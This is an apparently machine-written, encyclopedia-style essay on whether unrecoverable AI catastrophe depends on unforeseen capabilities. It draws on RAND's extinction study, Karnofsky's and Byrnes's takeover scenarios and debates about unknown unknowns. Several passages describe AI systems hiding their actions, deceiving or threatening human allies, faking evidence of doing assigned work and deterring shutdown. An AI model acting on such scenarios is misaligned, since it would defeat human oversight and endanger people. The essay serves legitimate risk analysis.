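# Unforeseen capabilities and AI catastrophe: mental exploits, computing speedups and nanotechnology

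## What it means for a capability to lie beyond anticipation

Some catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause would leave enough people alive and free for humanity to recover, but others would not. One line of argument in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do great harm and how to prevent it, holds that the unrecoverable disasters depend mostly on capabilities that people cannot now anticipate. On this view, an AI system would win because it could do something nobody had prepared for. The usual examples are signals or speech that exploit the human mind, very large gains in computing speed, and machines that assemble copies of themselves molecule by molecule. No single author seems to have made the whole argument in this form, which is a reconstruction from writers who were mostly making narrower points.

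### Superintelligence and takeover

The AI system in the argument is usually a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ, however. In October 2025, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for superintelligence research to stop. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the leading AI companies aim to build systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. The difference matters because a system that could outthink any one expert might still lose to ten thousand experts working together, and would then need some further advantage to take control.

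Genewein and colleagues also warn against treating a superintelligence as omnipotent. They write that even if progress continues far beyond human level, it would not necessarily be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or reshape matter at will with nanobots. Such nanobots are close to one of the three usual examples of unforeseen capabilities, so their possibility needs a separate argument.

An AI takeover happens when one or more AI systems seize control of the world against human wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes this from a few humans using AI to rule the rest, and from the world growing too complex for anyone to steer. He describes three kinds of disempowerment. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation leaves people unable to feed and house themselves and build decent lives. Under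 disenfranchisement, humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and he calls the case for expecting such systems speculative.

A survivable scenario is a catastrophe after which enough people remain alive and free to recover. A disaster that wrecked the food supply but left no hostile power in charge could be survivable, even if it killed many people. A catastrophe that permanently disenfranchised people would not be survivable in this sense, even if everyone lived.

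### Known and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon press briefing in early 2002. He later explained in *Known and Unknown* that known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge that we know exist. American officials knew, for instance, that they did not know the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme, and they could hope to find out by asking the right questions. Unknown unknowns are gaps that we do not know exist. In AI risk, a known unknown is a question we can state but cannot yet answer, while an unknown unknown is a possibility nobody has thought of.

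Rumsfeld first heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s, on a commission that assessed the threat from ballistic missiles. Its members worried that when some intelligence briefers had no information about an activity, they inferred that it had not happened and would not happen. His own leading example of an unknown unknown is the attack of September 2001, in which nineteen hijackers used airliners as guided missiles. The example is good but slightly awkward, because hijacking was a familiar crime, and in 2000 it would have been easy to say that terrorists might hijack an aircraft. The surprise was what the hijackers did next. Whether something was unforeseen can therefore depend on how specifically one describes it, which makes AI capabilities harder to sort too.

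### Strategies that nobody can list in advance

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do there. His example is a human novice playing a very strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do in the game, but can predict that it will not physically reach out and upset the board.

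The most common reason a capability can't be anticipated is that the opponent is smarter. In 1997, the IBM program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. The idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

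An onlooker who cannot predict a player's moves may still be able to predict the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion article to Yudkowsky's, illustrates this by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an onlooker, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random from that same distribution. The onlooker's forecast for any single turn is the same for both machines, but Deep Blue will probably win the game and RandomBlue will probably lose. If Deep Blue surprises the onlooker with a move that looked poor, the onlooker should suspect that the move is better than it looked, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

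Someone can therefore expect a superintelligence to prevail without being able to say how. But the chess case makes that expectation look better supported than it is. Onlookers know that chess games can be won and have seen strong programs win many of them. Nobody has seen an AI system take over the world, and whether one could is part of the dispute.

An AI system does not have to be smarter than humans to be uncontainable. Yudkowsky points out that a system less competent than a person overall could still surprise that person if it searched a range of possibilities that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

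### The air conditioner

A more severe condition holds when the agent knows facts that we lack. An agent is strongly uncontainable if we would not expect its strategies to work even after being told what they were. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a person from the tenth century (the eleventh in some tellings) who wants to cool a house. That person would think it sensible to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not think the same of a blueprint for an air conditioner.

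In an air conditioner, a motor compresses a vapour, which makes it hot. The hot vapour passes through coils outside the house, gives up its heat to the outdoor air and condenses into a liquid. The liquid then goes through a narrow valve into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates, turns very cold and draws heat out of the room. To see from a drawing of the machine that it will cool the house, a reader must know that compressing a gas heats it, that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates at low pressure, and that electricity can turn the motor. A tenth-century reader knew none of this in usable form. Such a reader could trace every pipe and perhaps even copy the device, but no amount of cleverness would reveal that it cools the house, because reasoning only draws out what its premises contain, and people needed centuries of experiment to get these premises.

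So the obstacle is a lack of evidence, which brilliance alone does not supply. Medieval people could understand an air conditioner, but Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody runs the machine or explains it to them. A demonstration would show them that it works. The chess novice is in a much better position, already knowing every rule. A novice who is shown a forced checkmate in advance, with all the replies, can check it line by line, so the chess program is uncontainable for the novice but not strongly uncontainable.

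Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from the website that hosted Yudkowsky's articles, adds that under the stronger condition we may be unable to set a low upper limit on how far an agent could succeed. Whether to expect strong uncontainability from a superintelligence is a separate question. The long record of technological surprises is a reason to expect it, though well-tested physics gives some reason for doubt.

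### Uncontainable in what?

Both conditions are relative to a domain. No agent is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because the game is so small that any adult can learn to play it perfectly, and even an unlimited intelligence can only draw against a perfect player.

That holds as long as the players can act only within the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that switches some of its computer's transistors so that they act as a radio, reaches the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The bribe is a joke, but the radio has a precedent. The entry *rich domain* describes an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which arranged transistors into a radio in the course of designing a clock circuit. Every game takes place in the real world, which allows more actions than the game's rules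 do. A related entry, *logical game*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of chess. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while nobody is looking. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics.

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for our own intelligence to search out all the best strategies, and its known workings do not let us easily rule out particular events. A domain can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Logical chess is far too large for a human to search, yet its rules forbid a great deal with certainty, such as a bishop moving to a square of the other colour. A strong program can therefore surprise us in logical chess but cannot use a rule we have never heard of. An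 agent can be strongly uncontainable only where the rules themselves are partly unknown. Arbital counts human psychology among the rich domains, and the physical world as a whole is richer still.

A large search space does not by itself help the more intelligent side, either. Arbital describes a problem with one good solution and nothing nearby to show that a search is getting closer to it. An advanced agent might do no better than a human on such a problem. Its advantage comes in domains where more thinking keeps finding improvements.

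### Where the three examples belong

A mental exploit is an input that makes a person act or believe as an attacker wants by using a regularity in how the brain works rather than by giving good reasons. A computing speedup is a large increase in the useful computation obtained from the same machines, energy or time, through better hardware or algorithms. Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build products by placing molecules in chosen positions. In some designs, these products include copies of the machines themselves.

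The philosopher Nick Bostrom touched on all three capabilities in *Existential Risks* (2002), so none of them is an unknown unknown. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of sudden extinctions, which he tried to rank roughly by probability. He mentioned mind-control technologies as a way a world government might make itself permanent, and he discussed the prospect of vast computing power in connection with simulated worlds. Arbital discusses all three in a context closer to AI takeover: molecular nanotechnology, psychological manipulation, and "hardware overhang", where developers run an early, inefficient AI system on an enormous amount of hardware that a later version can use far better.

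Bostrom left room for real unknown unknowns. Each of his four classes of existential risk includes an entry called "Something unforeseen", because he thought it would be foolish to assume that people had already imagined every serious danger. That entry excludes hazards people had foreseen, even remote ones such as supernovae. By that rule it also excludes mental exploits, computing speedups and molecular nanotechnology, which are known unknowns and only loosely called "unknown unknowns".

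The looseness arises because nobody can give an example of a possibility that nobody has thought of. Anyone who wants to discuss such dangers has to use the nearest known ideas as stand-ins. It is hard to judge how well these represent the rest, because they are the ideas people happened to think of, and the ones people missed may be different in kind. Even if mental exploits, computing speedups and nanotechnology all turned out to be impossible, other unforeseen capabilities might still be possible.

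The label is also partly right, for the reason the hijackings illustrated. A tenth-century householder could easily have asked whether there was a better way to cool a house, so the question was a known unknown, but nobody would have listed the compressor as a possible answer. Similarly, people today can ask whether some input would override a person's judgment without having any idea what it would look like, and they might not recognize a working example if it were described to them in advance.

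### Three tests

Once people have named a capability, they can examine it. A claim that it would decide a conflict between an AI system and humanity holds only if known physics allows the capability, someone (human or AI) could build it, and they could build it before people respond, for example by switching the system off or preparing a defence. For the physics, there is sometimes an existence proof, something already found in nature that shows a machine of that kind is possible.

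Machine chess shows how far apart the answers can be. There was never much doubt that a physical object could play master-level chess, because human masters are physical objects. The game is also finite, so a machine with enough time could in principle work through it. Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and others were publishing papers on chess machines in the 1950s, but the chronology in *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, shows that building a good one took decades. Programs first beat club players in the 1960s. In 1968 the International Master David Levy bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, though he lost one game, the first a master had ever lost to a computer. A program reached a master's rating in 1981, another beat a grandmaster in a match in 1988, and Deep Blue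 defeated Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997.

People who knew that the machine was possible still didn't know when it would arrive. Levy's opponents expected it too soon, and anyone who took his victory as proof that computers would never master chess was proved wrong in less than twenty years. According to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, modern programs play much better on much less computing power, so hardware was not the whole difficulty.

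Chess was an easy case for the timing test. If a champion machine had been a threat, people would have had about thirty years of warning between the first defeats of club players and the defeat of Kasparov, with public results at each stage. Human engineers did the work at human speed. Arbital treats capability gains that outpace people's ability to learn of them and respond as a separate danger, and this danger matters most for the timing test. A superintelligence could not change what physics allows, but it might need far less than forty years to get from the principle to the machine.

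## Why the scenarios people could not survive may depend on new capabilities

Unrecoverable disasters may depend on new capabilities because it is hard to kill everyone, or to subdue everyone for good. More than eight billion people are spread across the planet, many of them far from any likely target. An attacker using today's means would need willing helpers, enough time to finish before anyone stopped it, and power stations and factories that kept running after their human staff had gone. If new technology is the only way to meet these needs quickly, an AI catastrophe without it would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

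The argument could fail in several ways. Killing everyone by familiar means may be easier than it looks, and an attacker might be able to take control without killing many people. It might also overcome the obstacles through patience or superior numbers.

### The RAND study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction.

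The team considered what an AI system would have to do to leave no survivors through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate, and what obstacles it would face.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive who could start again.

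The RAND team was more worried about pandemics. Disease alone rarely wipes out a population. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat if an AI system could also reach the communities that cut themselves off. In passages of the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers write that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

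Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move to places where the climate was still bearable. But the team concluded that someone could make the whole planet uninhabitable by deliberately manufacturing far more powerful greenhouse gases on a large scale. They called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but admitted that they did not clearly see what part AI would play.

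In all three cases they thought extinction implausible unless someone deliberately tried to cause it. They also recognised that an attacker might combine several means, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The premise that familiar means would leave survivors is therefore well supported for nuclear weapons, but much less so for the other two.

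Vermeer's team also listed what an AI system would need to succeed. It would need extinction as its objective and control of the physical systems that do the damage. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have to find the remaining survivors after society collapsed, when its infrastructure would almost certainly be failing. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

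### Control without mass killing

Killing every human is much harder than defeating humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill all the inhabitants of a territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI system that won control of the world in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and with no deadline.

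The example is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a large army backed by German industry, and the Dutch had good reason to expect that army to keep winning. The occupation then relied on Dutch workers and officials, and it ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. An AI system with no army would first have to convince people that resistance was hopeless. But if it gained control of the whole world, there would be no other countries left to defeat it.

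The obstacles to conquest are much the same as those to extinction, even if they are lower. A conqueror that spares most people still needs some of them to cooperate, has to act before the rest can organise, and needs working factories and power stations.

### What would remove the obstacles

RAND did not connect its list of requirements to mental exploits, computing speedups or molecular nanotechnology. The fit is close, however.

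An AI system without a body needs people to rent buildings, accept deliveries and repair machines without asking questions. It can hire people or lie to them, but they may tell others about the work or discover the lie. A reliable mental exploit would turn anyone the system could reach into a helper, including the officials whose job was to shut it down. Ordinary persuasion might achieve some of this, but it has limits that a true exploit would not have.

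The need for helpers is also smaller if the plan begins with people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts, in which humans either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Human conspirators would already have an objective and some people willing to help.

A computing speedup would give people less time to respond. A system that could do a year's planning and programming in a day might finish before investigators had worked out what they were facing. But people may already be too slow, even without a speedup. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a massive cyberattack that nobody could attribute. About a week later in the game,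 they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's networks.

The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to deal with. The exercise assumed the agents had spread, so it is not evidence that real agents could do so. But it suggests that an attacker would not need an enormous speedup to stay ahead of a government that spends its first week working out who is responsible.

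AI systems run on chips from highly specialised factories and on electricity from grids that people maintain. The most ambitious designs for molecular nanotechnology would remove this dependence on human industry. They would let a system make what it needed from local materials, so people could not cut off its supplies. It is doubtful that anyone could develop such machines quickly.

An attacker might not need all of these capabilities at once, because one large advance could substitute for several smaller ones. A system that could control engineers' minds would not need to replace the engineers to keep their factories running. Nanotechnology might also produce much better computers.

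The match between obstacles and inventions is also too convenient, because once someone has listed the obstacles to a takeover, it is easy to name an invention that would remove each one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that a concrete scenario sets only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since a smarter attacker would do at least as well as the one in the story, probably by some other method. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system should restrict itself to three means.

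This is a fair criticism of any attempt to prove safety by going through a list. But a scenario sets a lower bound only if it would work, so one in which the AI system wins with a machine that is physically impossible, or that would take thirty years to build, sets no bound. RAND's failure to find a nuclear route to extinction is less comforting if a superintelligence could look further, but that does not mean another route exists.

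### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky challenges the claim most directly. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that humanity could lose to AI systems no more capable than people. He accepts that a superintelligence might manipulate human psychology or invent overpowering weapons, but he doesn't think the danger depends on it.

Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes vastly more computation than running it. Using cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming the system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computing power used to create it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age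 population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would try to set up a headquarters, a property where they could run servers and build equipment without people switching them off. They might recruit human allies through threats, deception or promises of good treatment later, and have these allies buy or rent the property in the allies' own names. Or they might take over a company's server farm and fake evidence that they were still doing the company's work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries today.

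He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people who have been keeping quiet can start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together. He also doesn't expect much protection from spreading AI systems across many companies and governments, if the systems are willing to cooperate with one another against humans.

The argument depends heavily on that last condition. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of discussion, that AI systems consistently want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. If half of them remained loyal, humans would have an equally large AI workforce on their side. His scenario also includes mild versions of the capabilities it is supposed to do without. The efficiency research is a computing speedup, and recruiting allies depends on persuasion, although neither has to go beyond what human engineers and fraudsters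 can do.

Even so, the argument refutes the strong claim that only exotic technology could defeat humanity. Several hundred million skilled AI workers that never sleep and share a purpose would be formidable opponents even with only existing technology. Karnofsky's AI systems need time to build up their numbers and property, and in his main scenario people provide most of both because doing so is profitable.

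### Takeover through robots and dependence

An AI system with still more time might not need to fight. Robots that could staff a power station or a chip factory would remove its dependence on human workers, and companies would gladly buy them. People might welcome these robots in a car plant even if they would bomb a secret army of the same machines.

The robot economy could then outgrow the human one. Its owners, or the AI systems managing it, would become the highest bidders for land, security services, political lobbying and the media. In early modern England, landlords enclosed common land that villagers had relied on, and the villagers had few ways to resist. People in an automated economy might lose land and influence in a similar way, through a long series of legal purchases. They could remain alive and fairly comfortable while becoming disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

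Several researchers take gradual routes as seriously as sudden ones. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until a critical event causes irreversible collapse. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative kind less likely, but grants that the hypothesis needs more support. In a survey response in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* says that humanity could lose power quickly to a rogue AI or more gradually, and that such an outcome could be more likely than not.

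Welburn and Kalra, two RAND researchers The Debrief also covers, are more hopeful. They do not think AI currently poses an irreversible threat, and they point to humanity's long history of overcoming great challenges. That history is somewhat reassuring, but it includes no contest with a nonhuman competitor that could make plans and develop technology.

The gradual route requires very large numbers of capable robots, but no mental exploits or molecular machines. Such robots would also be a new capability, though one that companies are openly trying to create. The gradual route also gives people years to change course. Whether they did would depend on politics and on how much they had come to rely on the machines.

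In one intermediate case, an AI system might secretly govern one country through human puppets and build its robot factories there before confronting the rest of the world. Chip factories would be the hardest part to automate, and foreign governments might notice the project and attack it while it was still vulnerable.

### The dispute over logistics

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks an AI system could become independent of people far sooner. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain's learning algorithm, to replace today's language models. He thinks it could match a human while running on about one consumer graphics chip. He says that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him about where AI is heading.

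Byrnes considers a standard objection to extinction scenarios, that an AI system that killed everyone would also destroy itself because nobody would be left to run the electrical grid and the chip factories. One answer is that it would wait a few decades while people built more robots and chips. Byrnes believes instead that AI systems could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and then rebuild on their own. He expects that enough chips will already exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, because each system will need so little hardware. Karnofsky reaches a similar number for a different reason, which is that creating the first system takes an enormous amount of hardware.

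In the discussion of the post, one critic argued that much of the fear of a fast takeover rests on a hidden assumption that a superintelligence could make logistics trivial. Armies and factories depend on long supply lines. The most ambitious kind of nanotechnology would remove the need for them, but the critic expected it to take at least a year of real-world experiments, and probably more. Programs that mastered games such as Go give a misleading impression of how fast this could happen, because losing a practice game wastes almost nothing, while a failed physical experiment uses up time and materials. Without nanotechnology, an AI system that wrecked civilisation would lose its electricity within days or weeks.

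Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human drops dead at once, leaving an AI system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last for about thirty years, and chips can last for decades if they are looked after. The robots could collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses to run more copies of the AI system, and could build more robots from scavenged parts. Eventually the copies would have to manufacture chips, but they could use methods that human companies reject as too slow and expensive. For instance, writing circuits with a beam of electrons takes far longer than printing them with extreme ultraviolet light, but the machines are much easier to build.

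The critic had been thinking of an AI system that drew its power from the grid. Once Byrnes pointed out that the one in his scenario did not, the critic agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. Other sceptics doubt this, because robots built from scrap by other robots might become less reliable with each generation while the original robots wore out.

The thought experiment makes a persuasive case that an AI system could survive without people, but it begins after everyone is dead, so it assumes the step RAND found hardest. A system that could run on scavenged parts for a century would still have to defeat eight billion people first, probably while depending on their data centres.

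Whether these scenarios depend on new capabilities also depends on how much hardware a mind requires. Suppose it takes ten chips and ten kilowatts to match one person. A system with the combined brainpower of ten billion people would then need a hundred billion chips and 100 terawatts of electricity, nearly thirty times what the world generates on average. If nanotechnology made computing a million times more efficient, 100 megawatts would be enough, and a single large data centre can draw more than that today. Byrnes estimates that a mind requires one chip, in which case a dangerous number of AI systems could run on existing hardware.

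Byrnes also questioned whether a takeover has to replace human industry. He pointed out that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with human intelligence and charisma, and that his opponents failed to stop him. The critic answered that Stalin took years, made and broke alliances, and inherited a working state and economy. Both points seem right. An AI dictator that kept people working would avoid most of the logistical problem, but it would have to gain power as slowly as human politicians do unless it could control people in some new way.

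### When the claim holds

The claim is strongest for a takeover within weeks or months in a world like today's, where there are few capable robots and power grids and chip factories need human staff. An AI system would have to keep those people working for it or do without them, and familiar technology offers no quick and reliable way to do either. A mental exploit might keep the workers obedient, and molecular nanotechnology might replace them. A computing speedup would probably not be enough by itself, because a system that thinks faster still has to wait for construction and deliveries.

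The claim is much weaker if AI systems have ten or twenty years. They could build up their numbers as Karnofsky describes, or gain through trade and employment what they could not seize by force. Abundant robots would weaken the claim further, because human workers would already be unnecessary when any conflict began. If Byrnes is right about hardware, even a small stock of robots might let an AI system survive after a sudden attack, although the attack itself would still be difficult.

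At present, AI systems need people to keep them running, while people could live without AI, though with some hardship. If farms, hospitals and armies came to rely on AI, shutting it down might do almost as much harm as leaving it on. An AI system would then not need a secret weapon to deter people from switching it off. But robots and economic dependence would grow visibly over years. An unforeseen capability matters most in a fast takeover, where people would have little chance to learn what they had missed.

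## Can anything be inferred about dangers nobody has thought of?

We can't examine a danger that nobody has thought of, but we can look at how often people failed to foresee the technologies that later mattered most, and ask whether we have any reason to expect to do better. Most of the case for worrying about unforeseen capabilities rests on this kind of induction from past cases.

### The argument from earlier generations

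The best army of 1800 would have had no chance against an army from 2000. The later soldiers were no cleverer, but they had radar, guided missiles and nuclear weapons. No general in 1800 could have prepared for these, because nobody then knew about radio waves or atomic nuclei. If earlier generations kept failing to foresee the decisive technologies of later ones, ours is very unlikely to be the first to foresee them all. A superintelligence might therefore find weapons that nobody has thought of.

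The history is more mixed than this suggests. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, although he wrongly imagined that they would keep exploding for days. People imagined flying machines for centuries before making them. They also imagined things that were never built, such as the nuclear-powered family car. Earlier lists of future technologies were incomplete and full of mistakes, but they had some value.

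Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about risk and chance, gives a reason such lists have gaps. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he imagines a Stone Age thinker who has to write a forecast for the tribe's chief planner. A forecast that leaves out the wheel will miss nearly everything important, but anyone who can describe a wheel already knows how to build one, and so has more or less invented it. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued earlier, on similar grounds, that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

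The argument works well for the wheel because a wheel is simple. With harder technologies, a good description can come long before a working machine. Physicists have known since the 1930s that nuclear fusion powers the sun, but engineers still cannot run a commercial fusion power station. Taleb's point applies best to inventions where having the idea is the difficult part. Those inventions would also give people the least warning, because little work remains once somebody has the idea.

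Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, makes a related argument about theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is safe only if they have considered the true theory. Stanford argues that in the past they often had not. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each developed a theory of heredity without thinking of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time about equally well and that later biologists took seriously. Stanford infers that today's scientists probably overlook good alternatives too. Some critics reply that modern science should do better than a few nineteenth-century naturalists because it employs far more people and searches more thoroughly.

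Stanford's warning about reasoning by elimination also applies to anyone who concludes that an AI system could not defeat humanity because it could not do so with missiles, a virus or any other weapon on a list. But his examples concern undiscovered explanations, while the argument about AI depends on undiscovered capabilities. A new theory has to agree with the observations that supported the old one, so it doesn't necessarily make new things possible. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, predicts almost exactly the same path for a cannonball as Newton's.

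Even if the induction is sound, it is weak evidence about timing. If a decisive, unforeseen technology appeared about once every fifty years, for example, the chance of one in any particular year would be about 2 per cent. An AI system that could do fifty years' worth of research in a single year would have about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one such discovery, assuming discoveries came at random at the old rate for a given amount of research. Past surprises are therefore good evidence that more will come eventually, but they support a surprise in the first weeks of a takeover only if AI would also speed up research enormously.

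### Does the argument prove too much?

In an online debate about AI risk, one participant objected that people must limit the scope of unknown unknowns, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify a fear of hidden aliens. If astronomers reported no sign of aliens, a believer could answer that the aliens were hiding or communicating in some way we don't know about. Likewise, if someone showed that an AI system could not use nanotechnology, a believer in AI danger could answer that it would use something else, so no evidence could count against either claim.

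The other side replied that the comparison confuses whether a superintelligence will arrive with what it could do if it did. Superintelligent aliens might well destroy us by some unimaginable means, and so might a superintelligent AI system. But there is no particular reason to expect aliens soon, while progress in computing and neuroscience gives some reason to expect advanced AI. This reply answers the comparison with aliens but not the complaint about evidence, since a person can accept that superintelligence is coming and still doubt what it could do.

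Suppose a person gives a probability of 2 per cent to a takeover using nanotechnology, 2 per cent to one using mental exploits, and 2 per cent to one using some unlisted method, for a total of 6 per cent. Then a physicist proves that the nanotechnology cannot work. If the takeovers that relied on it would not happen, the total should fall to about 4 per cent. If the person instead moves the lost 2 points to the unlisted methods, and would do the same after every refutation, then no refutation can lower the total.

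Keeping the total high is sometimes justified, however. If Kasparov had blocked one of Deep Blue's lines of attack, the machine would probably have found another. Similarly, ruling out nanotechnology would leave the risk of takeover near 6 per cent if an AI system that could have won with it would nearly always have had a second method. The argument therefore depends on whether there is good evidence that intelligence provides many methods. The defender of unknown unknowns accepted that if nobody could find any example in which superior intelligence would help an attacker, that would be some evidence that it doesn't help overall.

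### The record of greater intelligence

The same defender thought that people should study the general power of intelligence instead of assessing techniques one at a time. A chimpanzee that listed the ways humans might defeat chimpanzees, and found each unconvincing, would be making a serious mistake. If Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, had died before he thought of it, analysts might have made the same mistake by considering only cyberwar, noticing that humans can wage it too, and concluding that AI posed no special threat. Software engineers learned long ago that fixing each reported fault doesn't make a program secure. They also need protections, such as firewalls, that work against attacks they haven't thought of.

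History contains a few impressive examples of what intelligence can do, but intelligence was never the only difference. Humans have covered the planet with cities and farms, and no other animal has come close, but humans also had hands and language, and needed a very long time to accumulate what they know. The army of the year 2000 owed its advantage to two hundred years of experiments and factory building, which a clever newcomer might not be able to skip.

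The weaker side in these contests also often lost to things it could understand. The Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs had steel, gunpowder and resistance to diseases that killed huge numbers of their opponents, but they fought with ordinary attacks and sieges, helped by local peoples who resented Aztec rule. Chimpanzees are endangered because people clear their forests, hunt them and infect them with diseases. Most of these people aren't trying to exterminate chimpanzees, and killing even one is illegal in many places.

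The historical record gives some support to the fear that a superintelligence would defeat us, but less to the idea that it would need an unforeseen capability, because a combination of familiar advantages has often been enough.

### Hattiangadi's demand for details

In 2026 two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed about how much anyone has to know about a technology before worrying about it. In a video clip, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 completely baseless. People who make this claim usually appeal to recursive self-improvement, in which machines build machines smarter than themselves. She objected that nobody knows exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to do this, because if people knew, they would already have built machines smarter than themselves. She concluded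 that there is no rational basis for concern.

Her colleague Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replied in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that the argument would apply equally to every future technology, because the only fact it uses about superhuman AI is that it doesn't exist yet. Economists would then have no rational basis for forecasting growth, he argued, because growth depends mainly on inventions that nobody has made. Häggström likes Taleb's passage about the wheel and has quoted it several times, but he reads it as a call for humility about predictions, whereas Hattiangadi uses a similar thought to dismiss the danger.

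Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of nuclear weapons. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to be dismissive and the letter to Roosevelt had no rational basis, since the weapons did not exist.

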